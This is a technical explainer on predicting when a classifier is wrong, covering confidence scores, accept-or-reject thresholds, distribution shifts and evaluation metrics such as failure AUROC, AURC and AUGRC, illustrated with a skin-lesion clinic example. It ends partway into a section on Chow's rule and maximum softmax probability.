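# Predicting When a Classifier Is Wrong: Methods of Misclassification Detection and How They Are Tested

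## What failure prediction is

Failure prediction, also called misclassification detection or failure detection, is the task of giving each of a classifier's answers a score that should be high when the answer is right and low when it is wrong. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or "benign" or "malignant" for a photograph of a skin lesion. It returns a class for every input, even when it is unlikely to be right. The scores let the operator act on high-scoring answers and hand low-scoring ones to a person.

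### A classifier in a skin clinic

A clinic might photograph skin lesions through a dermatoscope, a magnifier with its own light, and use a neural network to classify each image as benign or malignant. It would accept the network's answer in clear cases and refer the rest to a dermatologist. He, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Deep Learning*, recommend this arrangement for automatic diagnosis in general. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, trained a classifier like the clinic's on images from four public collections.

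The network works in layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. The second-to-last layer produces a vector, called the penultimate features, that represents the image using features the network learned in training. The last layer turns this vector into one raw score per class, called a logit.

A toy classifier has three features and two classes, benign and malignant. The benign logit equals the first feature, and the malignant logit equals half the second. An image with features (2, 1, 0) therefore gets logits of 2.0 and 0.5. The third feature doesn't affect either logit, so an image with features (2, 1, 9) gets the same logits, even if no training image had a third feature above 1. Real networks usually have many more features than classes, so very different feature vectors can produce the same logits.

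A function called softmax turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

For logits of 2.0 and 0.5, the exponentials are about 7.39 and 1.65, which gives 0.82 for benign and 0.18 for malignant. The classifier predicts the class with the largest output, here benign.

### The accept-or-reject rule

Write $\hat{y}(x)$ for the predicted class of an input $x$ and $y$ for its true class. The failure label is

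$$e(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{y}(x) \neq y \\ 0 & \text{if } \hat{y}(x) = y \end{cases}$$

A researcher with a labelled test set can compute $e(x)$ for every image. The clinic can't, at least not when it has to decide: the true class comes from a biopsy, which arrives later or not at all. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 works on deployed systems, describe missing labels as a common condition at runtime. So the clinic needs a stand-in for $e(x)$ that requires no label. That stand-in is the confidence score $s(x)$, any number that should be higher when the prediction is correct. Together with a threshold $\tau$ it gives the rule

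$$\text{output}(x) = \begin{cases} \hat{y}(x) & \text{if } s(x) \geq \tau \quad \text{(accept)} \\ \text{refer to a doctor} & \text{if } s(x) < \tau \quad \text{(reject)} \end{cases}$$

*Survey on Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Networks* (Hasan, Abdar and colleagues, 2023) uses this form of the rule. Some works, such as *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks* (Lust and Condurache, 2020), reverse the sign, so that high values indicate a problem. The choice makes no substantive difference, but a reader who overlooks it can easily misread a table.

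Eight made-up lesions illustrate the rule. The score is the larger of the two softmax outputs, and lesion E is the toy image from above.

| Lesion | Predicted | True | Score | Failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | benign | benign | 0.99 | no |
| B | malignant | malignant | 0.97 | no |
| C | benign | malignant | 0.95 | yes |
| D | benign | benign | 0.90 | no |
| E | benign | benign | 0.82 | no |
| F | malignant | benign | 0.74 | yes |
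| G | benign | benign | 0.66 | no |
| H | malignant | benign | 0.55 | yes |

With $\tau = 0.80$ the clinic accepts A to E and refers F, G and H. Coverage is the share of inputs whose predictions the system accepts,

$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{\text{number of inputs with } s(x) \geq \tau}{\text{number of inputs}}$$

and here it is 5/8, or 62.5%. The rule catches two of the three failures. It also sends the doctor G, on which the network was right. Lesion C goes through with a wrong answer and a high score, and that is a silent failure: a failure that the system accepts because the score is above the threshold. Bungert and colleagues describe silent failures as the cases that break both the classifier and its confidence score.

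Raising the threshold reduces silent failures but also lowers coverage. At 0.96 there are no silent failures, but coverage drops to 25%, and the doctor reads six images, three of which the network had classified correctly. At 0.70 coverage rises to 75%, but C and F are silent failures. *UQMIA* (2026), a tutorial on uncertainty in medical imaging, frames the choice as a question for hospitals: how accurate can the system be if doctors review a given share of the cases?

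No threshold accepts all five right answers and refers all three wrong ones, because G, which is right, scores below C and F, which are wrong. Only a different score that ranked C, F and H at the bottom could do that. Finding a score that ranks answers better is a separate task from choosing a threshold, and most research on failure prediction is about finding the score. Only the order of the scores matters for that task. If the clinic squared every score and the threshold, it would accept and refer exactly the same lesions.

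The failure label also does not record how serious an error is. The error on C sends a patient home with a malignant lesion, while the error on F alarms a patient who has nothing serious, yet each counts as one failure. A clinic that cares about the difference has to specify separately how serious each type of error is.

### Five conditions of use

The way new images differ from the training images can affect how often a classifier fails and whether its score indicates those failures. Five conditions cover the most important cases.

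| Condition | What differs from training | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data like the training data | only the individual patients | new patients, same clinics and cameras |
| Corruption | image quality | motion blur, noise, a change in brightness |
| Unseen subclass | the kinds of thing inside a known class | actinic keratosis, a malignant subtype in the classifier's labelling, missing from the training set |
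| New site | place, equipment and protocol | images from a hospital in Barcelona that supplied no training images |
| New class | what the image shows | a burn, which is neither a benign nor a malignant lesion |

The first four follow the experiments of Bungert and colleagues, who call the second corruption shift, the third manifestation shift and the fourth acquisition shift. They produced the corruptions by altering images. For the other two shifts, they used the records attached to the images to choose a group to hold back from training. In the skin data, they held back two lesion subtypes, one benign and one malignant, for manifestation shift, and all images from one hospital for acquisition shift. For chest X-rays, they pooled three large collections, kept only the diagnoses common to all three, and held back one collection as the new site. For CT scans of lung nodules, they held back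 the nodules with spiky outlines.

Corruption, unseen subclasses and new sites are all forms of covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the set of classes and the correct labels do not. The network was not trained on any actinic keratoses, but "malignant" is still the correct label for one, and the network may well predict it. Under new-class shift, none of the available labels is correct. A burn, for example, belongs to neither of the two classes, so any prediction that the clinic accepts for it is a mistake.

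Much of the literature uses "out-of-distribution" for both kinds of shift. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025), for instance, lists new object classes alongside unusual viewpoints and textures. It treats adversarial inputs, which an attacker alters to force an error, as a separate danger. Adversarial inputs also fall outside the five conditions.

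### Neighbouring tasks

Failure prediction tries to detect a classifier's errors without changing its answers, whereas improving accuracy reduces the number of errors. The two are easy to confuse in practice because the number of silent failures depends on both. If a network misclassifies 2 images in 100 and its score catches neither error, 2 silent failures remain. If another network misclassifies 20 in 100 and its score catches 16 of them, 4 remain. The clinic would be safer with the first network, even though the second network's score is much better at detecting errors.

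Calibration, the agreement between a classifier's stated confidence and how often it is right, is also different from failure prediction. A network that gives every image a confidence of 0.80 and is right on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its score does not help choose which images to refer.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether an input comes from outside the training distribution, whether or not the classifier errs on it. A sharp image from the Barcelona hospital may count as out-of-distribution even though the network classifies it correctly, in which case a referral wastes the doctor's time. A borderline mole from the home clinic may be an ordinary input and still get the wrong label. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) separates the two questions by using two scores, each with its own threshold. The system first checks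 whether the input is familiar, and if it is, checks whether to trust the label.

### Four research traditions

Much of the confusion in this field arose because four groups of researchers worked on scores of this kind under different names and with different tests.

Selective classification is the oldest of these traditions. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) cites papers by Chow and by Hellman, both from 1970, on classifiers that may decline to answer. Selective classification treats the classifier and the rule for declining as one system and tries to make the whole system perform well. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) distinguishes the ways of stating that goal. One can assign a penalty to each kind of error and to each refusal, which would account for the difference between lesions C and F. One can also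 fix the coverage and minimise the errors, or fix the tolerable error rate and maximise the coverage.

According to *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026), misclassification detection grew out of this work when deep networks arrived. It takes the classifier as given and tries to tell its right predictions from its wrong ones. The term's scope is unsettled. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) limits it to errors on data like the training data, whereas Bungert and colleagues also test for failures under corruption, new subtypes and new hospitals. The broader usage suits the clinic better, since a doctor needs warning of a wrong answer whatever caused it.

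*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) groups OOD detection with anomaly detection, novelty detection, open set recognition and outlier detection, all of which define a normal range of data and look for data outside it.

Uncertainty quantification starts from the reasons a prediction is uncertain. He and colleagues distinguish data uncertainty, which comes from noise or overlapping classes, from model uncertainty, which comes from gaps in training. When experts themselves disagree about a lesion, the uncertainty is in the data, and more training images would not resolve it. More images would help with a rare subtype that the network has hardly seen, which is a case of model uncertainty.

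Methods from every tradition produce a number for each input, and the clinic can use any such number as $s(x)$ in the accept-or-reject rule. It therefore makes sense to compare the methods on one task.

### How surveys divide the methods

Several surveys cover parts of this topic, and each groups the methods differently. Those on rejection focus on how the score relates to the classifier. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish a rejector that works separately from the classifier, one that depends on the classifier's output, and one built into the same model. They also classify methods by the reason for rejecting an input, which is either ambiguity, where the model cannot determine the right answer in that region of the data, or novelty, where the input is unlike the training data. Hasan and colleagues, who reviewed 76 papers on neural networks, group methods by whether the rejector is created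 after the classifier's training or during it.

Surveys of uncertainty group methods by the type of model or by the source of uncertainty. *A survey of uncertainty in deep neural networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2023) uses four groups: single networks, Bayesian networks (which learn a distribution over their weights instead of one fixed set), ensembles of several networks, and test-time augmentation, which runs altered copies of the input through one network. In their survey, He and colleagues group methods by the kind of uncertainty each captures, because they argue that grouping by model type hides this. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey from July 2026, concentrates on ensembles and approximate Bayesian methods for classification.

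Schotschneider and colleagues classify monitors by whether they watch the network's inputs, its internal representations or its outputs. The review by Naveed and colleagues covers a neighbouring field, in which engineers track a deployed system for drifting data and falling accuracy over time. The clinic can learn from such tracking that something went wrong this month, but not whether the classifier is wrong about lesion C.

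These schemes can put the same method in different categories. Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary, is an output monitor in one survey and a Bayesian method in another. For failure prediction, it is more useful to sort scores by the evidence they use. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026), a paper on silent failures of image classifiers, partly does this by grouping methods into logit-based methods, feature-space methods and dedicated failure predictors.

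With agreement included, there are four families of methods. The first reads the score from the classifier's own output. Its standard baseline is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the largest softmax output, which is the score used in the table of lesions. MSP is a post-hoc score, meaning one can compute it from a trained classifier without retraining it. The second family trains another model to predict whether the classifier is right. ConfidNet, for example, adds a small network that takes the penultimate features as input. The third measures distance from the training data, so it would flag the image with features (2, 1, 9) even though its logits look ordinary. The fourth measures agreement, either between several networks that start training from different random weights or between one network's predictions on slightly altered copies of the same image.

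## How detection quality is measured

The four families produce scores on different scales. A softmax output lies between 0 and 1, a distance can be any positive number, and a vote among five networks takes only a few values. To compare the scores, researchers compute each one on a labelled test set, sort the predictions by score and check where the misclassified examples appear in the list. Several metrics summarize that list as one number, and which of two scores is better can depend on the metric.

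The following example uses two rankings of ten predictions, each sorted by confidence with the most confident at rank 1. Each ranking contains two errors, so accuracy is 80% in both. The errors are at ranks 3 and 10 in the first (the 3/10 ranking) and at ranks 6 and 7 in the second (the 6/7 ranking). Below, $N$ is the number of predictions, $F$ the number of failures, $s_i$ the score at rank $i$, and $e_i$ the failure label at that rank.

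### Failure AUROC

Failure AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. To compute it, check every pair of one correct prediction and one failure, and count a tie as half:

$$\text{AUROC}_f = \frac{1}{F(N-F)} \sum_{i:\,e_i=0}\ \sum_{j:\,e_j=1} \left( \mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = s_j] \right)$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Eight correct predictions and two failures make 16 pairs. In the 3/10 ranking, two correct predictions rank above the failure at rank 3 and eight rank above the failure at rank 10, so 10 of the 16 pairs are in the right order and failure AUROC is 0.625. In the 6/7 ranking, five correct predictions rank above each failure, so failure AUROC is again 0.625. A perfect ranking has a failure AUROC of 1, and random scores average 0.5.

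Moving a failure down past one correct prediction raises failure AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranked list. A high AUROC can still leave a lot to review. With 9,900 correct predictions and 100 failures, an AUROC of 0.95 means that the average failure has 495 correct predictions below it. A doctor checking the list from the bottom up would read all 495 before reaching that failure.

### Precision-recall area and false positive rate at 95% recall

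The area under the precision-recall curve comes in two versions, which *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) calls AUPR-Success and AUPR-Error. AUPR-Error treats the failures as the things to find. Start with the least confident prediction and read upwards. At each failure, note the precision, meaning the share of the predictions read so far that are failures, and then average those values:

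$$\text{AUPR-Error} = \frac{1}{F} \sum_{j:\,e_j=1} \frac{\sum_{i \geq j} e_i}{N-j+1}$$

When the 3/10 ranking is read from the bottom, the failures come first (precision 1) and eighth (precision 2/8), for an average precision of 0.625. In the 6/7 ranking they come fourth (1/4) and fifth (2/5), for an average of 0.325. AUPR-Success treats the correct predictions as the positives, and the ranking is read from the top. The 6/7 ranking scores higher on this measure, at 0.916 against 0.876 for the 3/10 ranking.

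AUPR-Error also depends on how often the classifier errs, since random scores give an AUPR-Error roughly equal to the error rate. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) notes that a higher value can therefore come from better detection or from a worse classifier. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) adds that the metric typically peaks at the start of training, when the classifier makes the most mistakes.

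The false positive rate at 95% recall looks at a single threshold. Let $\tau_{95}$ be the highest threshold at which the system accepts at least 95% of the correct predictions. Then

$$\text{FPR@95} = \frac{\text{number of failures with } s \geq \tau_{95}}{F}$$

With eight correct predictions, accepting at least 95% of them means accepting all eight. When the failures are at ranks 3 and 10, the system must accept ranks 1 to 9, which include one of the two failures (50%). When the failures are at ranks 6 and 7, it must accept everything, including both failures (100%). The value is low only when failures are at the very bottom of the list. The order higher up doesn't matter, so moving the failure at rank 3 to rank 1 would leave the value unchanged.

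### The risk-coverage curve and its areas

An operator wants to know how many errors get through at a given level of automation. Suppose the system accepts the $k$ most confident predictions, so that coverage is $k/N$. Selective risk is the error rate among the accepted predictions. Generalized risk divides the same errors by all inputs, accepted or not:

$$R(k) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i \qquad\qquad G(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i$$

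The risk-coverage curve plots $R$ against coverage.

| Coverage | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective risk, 3/10 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Selective risk, 6/7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Generalized risk, 3/10 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
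| Generalized risk, 6/7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Averaging each row over all coverages gives the two areas:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R(k) \qquad\qquad \text{AUGRC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} G(k)$$

AURC is 0.153 for the 3/10 ranking and 0.112 for the 6/7 ranking, and lower is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets it as the expected selective risk when someone picks the target coverage uniformly at random. Traub, Bungert and colleagues introduced AUGRC in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024). AUGRC is the share of all inputs that become silent failures, averaged over coverages, and it is 0.09 for both rankings.

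Even a perfect score has an AURC above zero, because at full coverage the system accepts every error. E-AURC, from *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018), subtracts that unavoidable part:

$$\text{E-AURC} = \text{AURC} - \text{AURC}^*, \qquad \text{AURC}^* \approx r + (1-r)\ln(1-r)$$

$\text{AURC}^*$ is the value for a perfect ranking with the same number of errors, and the approximation holds for large test sets with error rate $r$. In the example, a perfect ranking has its errors at ranks 9 and 10 and an exact AURC of 0.031, so E-AURC is 0.122 for the 3/10 ranking and 0.081 for the 6/7 ranking. People use E-AURC to judge the ranking apart from the classifier's accuracy. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) does this for malware detectors. However, E-AURC still depends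 partly on accuracy. Random scores have an expected AURC of $r$, so their E-AURC is about 0.05 at a 5% error rate and 0.18 at 20%, although they are equally useless in both cases.

| Metric | Better when | 3/10 ranking | 6/7 ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure AUROC | higher | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| AUPR-Error | higher | 0.625 | 0.325 |
| AUPR-Success | higher | 0.876 | 0.916 |
| FPR at 95% recall | lower | 50% | 100% |
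| AURC | lower | 0.153 | 0.112 |
| E-AURC | lower | 0.122 | 0.081 |
| AUGRC | lower | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The two rankings tie on two metrics, the 3/10 ranking scores better on two, and the 6/7 ranking scores better on three. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proves that, for two systems of equal accuracy, one is at least as good everywhere on the ROC curve (correct predictions accepted against failures accepted) exactly when it is at least as good everywhere on the risk-coverage curve. In that case, AUROC, AURC and AUGRC all agree. Here the risk-coverage curves cross at 60% coverage, so metrics can disagree depending on which part of the curve they emphasise.

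### Why confident errors dominate AURC

An error at rank $r$ is among the accepted predictions for every $k$ from $r$ to $N$. Each time, it adds $1/k$ to selective risk but only $1/N$ to generalized risk. Its total contributions are therefore

$$\text{to AURC: } \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=r}^{N}\frac{1}{k} \qquad\qquad \text{to AUGRC: } \frac{N-r+1}{N^2}$$

In the ranking with errors at ranks 3 and 10, the first error contributes 0.143 to AURC and the second contributes 0.010, so the first makes up 93% of the total. Errors at ranks 6 and 7 would contribute 0.065 and 0.048. Moving an error from rank 1 to rank 2 lowers AURC by 0.1, while moving one from rank 9 to rank 10 lowers it by 0.011. Each such one-rank move lowers AUGRC by 0.01.

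*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) derives a compact form of AURC for large samples. Each error has weight $-\ln(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of predictions with a score no higher than that of the error. These weights average 1, so AURC is the ordinary error rate with more weight on errors among predictions with higher scores. The weight is 0.69 at the median, 2.3 at the 90th percentile and 6.9 at the 99.9th, and it has no upper limit. In AUGRC, the weight is $q$, which never exceeds 1.

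Traub and colleagues found a case where a few very confident errors determined which of two methods had the better AURC. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, they compared a score that a network learns during training with one based on Monte Carlo dropout. The learned score had the more accurate classifier and the better failure AUROC, but its AURC was worse. Its classifier made 446 errors, and four very confident ones produced the peaks in the selective-risk curve up to about 27% coverage. The photographs behind the most confident errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so a few labelling mistakes in the test set can determine which method has the better AURC.

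### When a method changes the classifier

In the ten-prediction example, the classifier's accuracy stays fixed and only the ranking differs. But many methods retrain the network or average several networks, and this changes which answers are wrong. Suppose a new training method turns the two least confident correct predictions in the 3/10 ranking, at ranks 8 and 9, into errors. Errors are now at ranks 3, 8, 9 and 10. Of the 24 pairs of a correct prediction and an error, 20 are in the right order, so failure AUROC rises from 0.625 to 0.833. E-AURC also improves, falling from 0.122 to 0.095. Yet the new system makes no fewer errors at any coverage, and it makes more from 80% upwards. AURC and AUGRC both get worse, with AURC rising from 0.153 to 0.208 and AUGRC from 0.09 to 0.14.

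Ding and colleagues did the same to a real network, a DenseNet they trained on CIFAR-10. They counted some of its least confident correct predictions on the 10,000 test images as wrong. With 300 added errors, accuracy fell from 95.3% to 92.3%, while failure AUROC rose from 93.7% to 98.1% and AUPR-Error from 43% to 92%. Adding only 20 errors raised AUPR-Error to 52%. AURC got worse, as it should, rising from 0.44% to 0.61%.

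*Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) concludes that AUROCs from different models are not comparable, because each model makes its own errors and so poses a different detection problem. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) disputes that this matters in practice. Across 523 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, it found a rank correlation of only 0.03 between failure AUROC and accuracy, and the model with the highest AUROC had the fourth-highest accuracy.

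The near-zero correlation between AUROC and accuracy across hundreds of models is good evidence that AUROC does not generally favour weak classifiers. In many individual comparisons, however, extra easy errors could still have raised AUROC. The low correlation also means that AUROC gives almost no information about accuracy, which an operator needs when choosing between two complete systems. These problems do not arise when all the confidence scores being compared come from the same classifier, and failure AUROC is then a reasonable choice.

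### Five requirements and the AUGRC formula

Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC in 2022 because it covers accuracy and ranking in one number. Two years later, some of the same researchers, writing with Traub, changed their minds and set out five requirements for a metric that averages over thresholds.

| Requirement | What the metric must do | Examples that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | respond to both accuracy and ranking quality | failure AUROC |
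| Monotonicity | improve whenever one of the two improves and the other stays fixed | AURC, E-AURC, failure AUROC |
| Ranking interpretability | measure a ranking by its distance in swaps from the perfect order | AURC, E-AURC |
| Score flexibility | work with any confidence score | log loss, Brier score |
| Error flexibility | work with measures of error other than right or wrong | failure AUROC |

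Log loss and the Brier score are computed from the classifier's probabilities, so they don't apply to confidence scores based on distances or votes. They also combine ranking and calibration in a single number.

AURC fails the monotonicity requirement. Moving the two errors from ranks 3 and 10 to ranks 5 and 7 leaves accuracy unchanged and worsens failure AUROC from 0.625 to 0.5625, yet AURC improves from 0.153 to 0.132. Whether this is a flaw depends on accepting the third requirement, which defines ranking quality by the number of swaps. Someone who considers errors at the top worse than errors in the middle would want AURC to behave this way.

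AUGRC meets all five. For ordinary right-or-wrong errors it follows from accuracy $a$ and failure AUROC alone:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC}_f)\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

The first term is the amount added by ranking failures above correct predictions, and the second remains even with a perfect ranking. For the example, this gives 0.375 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.02 = 0.08. The sum over ten coverages gave 0.09. The difference is $(1-a)/(2N)$, which approaches zero as the test set grows. Random scores give $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)$, and the worst possible value is 0.5.

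AUGRC is the probability that the system accepts a randomly drawn input and misclassifies it, when the threshold is the score of a second randomly drawn input. Traub and colleagues instead describe it as the probability that a random pair consists of either two failures or a failure scored above a correct prediction, but that probability is twice AUGRC. For example, if a classifier is always wrong, every pair consists of two failures, so the probability is 1, while AUGRC is 0.5.

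The formula also lets us compute AUGRC from published figures. Ding and colleagues' numbers give about 0.0039 for the original DenseNet and 0.0043 for the version with 300 added errors, which correctly ranks the original as better. AUGRC depends heavily on accuracy. A network that errs on 2% of inputs and has random scores gets 0.01, which is better than the 0.02 of a network that errs on 20% but ranks its inputs perfectly. But a clinic that planned to refer a fifth of its images would be better off with the second network, because it would then make no silent errors.

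Traub and colleagues tested whether the choice of metric matters in practice by ranking 13 scores on six datasets, using the FD-Shifts benchmark. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the six datasets. Under each metric, the ranking was stable across 500 random resamples of each test set, so the differences come from the metrics and not from chance. The experiment can't show which metric's ranking is better.

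### Which coverages matter

AURC averages selective risk over coverage, while AUGRC averages generalized risk, which is selective risk multiplied by coverage. At any fixed coverage, the two risks therefore rank two systems identically. The metrics can rank systems differently only because AUGRC gives low coverages less weight in the average.

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, argue for the opposite emphasis. High-stakes uses require a low error rate, which often means accepting only a small share of answers, and AURC is most sensitive in that range. They used AURC's weights as a training reward for language models and tested the models on medical exam questions with a target accuracy of 75%. Their best model answered 3% of the questions and got 79% of those right, and for a system like that the ranking of the other 97% hardly matters.

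This is a fair defence of AURC for such uses, but it is an even better argument for measuring error at the coverage that will be used. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a lower AURC doesn't guarantee more coverage at a given target risk, and they also report accuracy at 10%, 25% and 50% coverage. In the ten-prediction example, a clinic that accepts half of the predictions has no errors with the 6/7 ranking and a 20% error rate with the 3/10 ranking. If it accepts nine, the error rates are 22% and 11%, so the 3/10 ranking is better. Traub and colleagues suggest averaging generalized risk over only the useful range of coverage when that range is known.

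### Errors that differ in cost

A missed cancer and a false alarm get the same failure label, so none of the metrics above distinguishes between them. If the 3/10 ranking contains one error of each kind, swapping their positions leaves every metric unchanged.

*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that two systems with errors at the same ranks have the same AURC and E-AURC, even if one system's errors are far more serious. Its alternative metric, UtilityAUC, assigns +1 to a correct answer and $-L_i$ to a wrong answer to question $i$, where $L_i$ measures how serious that error is. It also assigns values to refusals. The metric averages the total value over all coverages and rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1.

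AURC and UtilityAUC can rank the same two systems in opposite orders. For example, two systems might differ only at ranks 3 and 7, where each makes one error. The first system's error is at rank 7 and has a penalty of 10, while the second's is at rank 3 and has a penalty of 1. AURC is lower (better) for the first system because its error comes later. UtilityAUC is higher (better) for the second, and would be for any penalty at rank 7 above about 3.3.

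Lei and colleagues show that multiplying each error in AURC by its cost is not enough to repair the metric, because it still gives no credit for correct answers. Suppose one answer has a 10% chance of being right and costs 0.1 if wrong, while another has a 90% chance and costs 1. Their expected costs are 0.09 and 0.10, so the cost-weighted metric favours ranking the first answer higher, even though it is probably wrong. AUGRC can also use costs in place of right-or-wrong labels, but Lei and colleagues object that it assigns no value to rejected cases and so can't distinguish a sensible refusal from a needless one.

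The argument is sound and applies directly to medicine, but it is difficult to assign a severity to each error. Lei and colleagues had language models compare their 15,000 questions four at a time and pick those where an error would be most and least serious. On 1,500 questions, the resulting order had a rank correlation of 0.71 with judgements by 25 people. This supports the order of the severities, but UtilityAUC also depends on their values. If all errors are equally serious, the same ranking is best for both AURC and UtilityAUC, so using the simpler AURC loses little when severities are similar.

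### Ties and small numbers of errors

Scores often tie, for instance when several softmax outputs round to 1.00. Suppose that the top four predictions in the 3/10 ranking tie, one of them being the error. Depending on the order in which the file happens to list them, AURC comes out anywhere from 0.120 to 0.303. *ShiftGuard* (2026) removes the arbitrariness by averaging over all orders. If $t$ predictions with $a$ errors come before a tied group of $g$ predictions with $b$ errors, the expected selective risk after accepting $j$ of the group is

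$$\mathbb{E}[R(t+j)] = \frac{a + jb/g}{t+j}$$

In the example, this is 1/4 at each of the first four steps, and AURC is 0.195. Lei and colleagues also average over ties, which is necessary because their main comparison of 20 language models uses a score with only two values, answer or refuse.

Other conventions also affect AURC. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points of the curve with straight lines and divides by the width of the coverage range, which would make AURC 0.159 for the 3/10 ranking instead of 0.153. The paper also warns against pooling predictions from models trained on different portions of the data, because their confidence values are scaled differently and the pooled AURC can differ appreciably from the average of the models' separate AURCs. These choices matter little within a study that treats every score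 alike, but they make small differences between papers hard to interpret.

A more serious problem is that accurate classifiers produce few errors. Two failures can occupy ten ranks in 45 ways, and 16 of those give a failure AUROC of 0.625 or more, so 36% of the time a random score would do at least as well as either example ranking. AURC is even more fragile because one or two confident errors can account for much of its value. Zhou and colleagues also show that estimates of AURC from finite test sets are generally biased, though they approach the true value as the set grows. At 99% accuracy, a test set of 10,000 images contains only 100 failures, and those 100 determine how precisely two scores can be compared.

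## Confidence scores read from the classifier's output

The simplest confidence scores use only the logits and softmax outputs the classifier already produces. The standard one is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), and the argument for it relies on a result about ideal classifiers that is older than deep learning.

### Chow's rule

In 1957 C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for deciding which answers to withhold, according to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019). The argument uses the true probability $P(k \mid x)$ that an input $x$ belongs to class $k$. A prediction $\hat{y}(x)$ fails with probability

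$$r(x) = 1 - P(\hat{y}(x) \mid x)$$

Suppose a clinic accepts an image with a failure probability of 0.30 and refers one with a failure probability of 0.10. Swapping the two decisions keeps coverage the same and lowers the expected number of errors by 0.20. The clinic can keep swapping until no referred image has a lower failure probability than an accepted one. The best ranking therefore runs from the lowest failure probability $r(x)$ to the highest, whatever the coverage. If the softmax outputs equal the true probabilities, $r(x)$ is one minus the largest output, so ranking by MSP, as in Chow's rule, is optimal.

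*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* proves that this ranking is optimal whether the goal is to minimize expected loss, limit selective risk or reach a required coverage. Only the threshold depends on the goal. For example, if an error has a loss of 1 and a referral has a loss of 0.2, the clinic should accept a prediction when its MSP is at least 0.8. The result also holds for a mediocre classifier, as long as $r(x)$ refers to the class it actually predicts.

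Even with an optimal ranking, some accepted predictions will be wrong. When the true probability of the predicted class is 0.95, one in twenty such predictions is wrong on average, and the inputs don't contain the information needed to tell which.

The step from $r(x)$ to MSP depends on two assumptions. One is that all errors are equally harmful, which is easy to relax by ranking predictions by expected loss instead. Suppose a missed cancer has a loss of 10 and a false alarm has a loss of 1. A "benign" prediction with a 10% chance of being wrong then has an expected loss of 1.0, while a "malignant" prediction with a 40% chance of being wrong has an expected loss of 0.4, so the clinic should accept the "malignant" prediction first even though it is less certain.

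The other premise, that the outputs are the true class probabilities, fails for neural networks. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) states that these probabilities cannot be known exactly in practice. Training pushes the outputs towards them, because the usual loss, cross-entropy, is lowest when the two match (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024, *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*). But a network is trained on a finite sample and fits some kinds of input better than others. Developers also often tune modern classifiers for accuracy, not for the quality of their probabilities (Cattelan and Silva, 2023, *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*).

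Chow's rule, though, only needs answers ranked correctly by how likely they are to be right, not exact probabilities. A network's outputs can be far from the true probabilities and still rank its answers well, and a different score can beat MSP only by ranking them better.

### The scores and their formulas

For every score in the table, a higher value means higher confidence. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) converts entropy, energy and DOCTOR to follow this convention, with some rescaling that does not affect the order.

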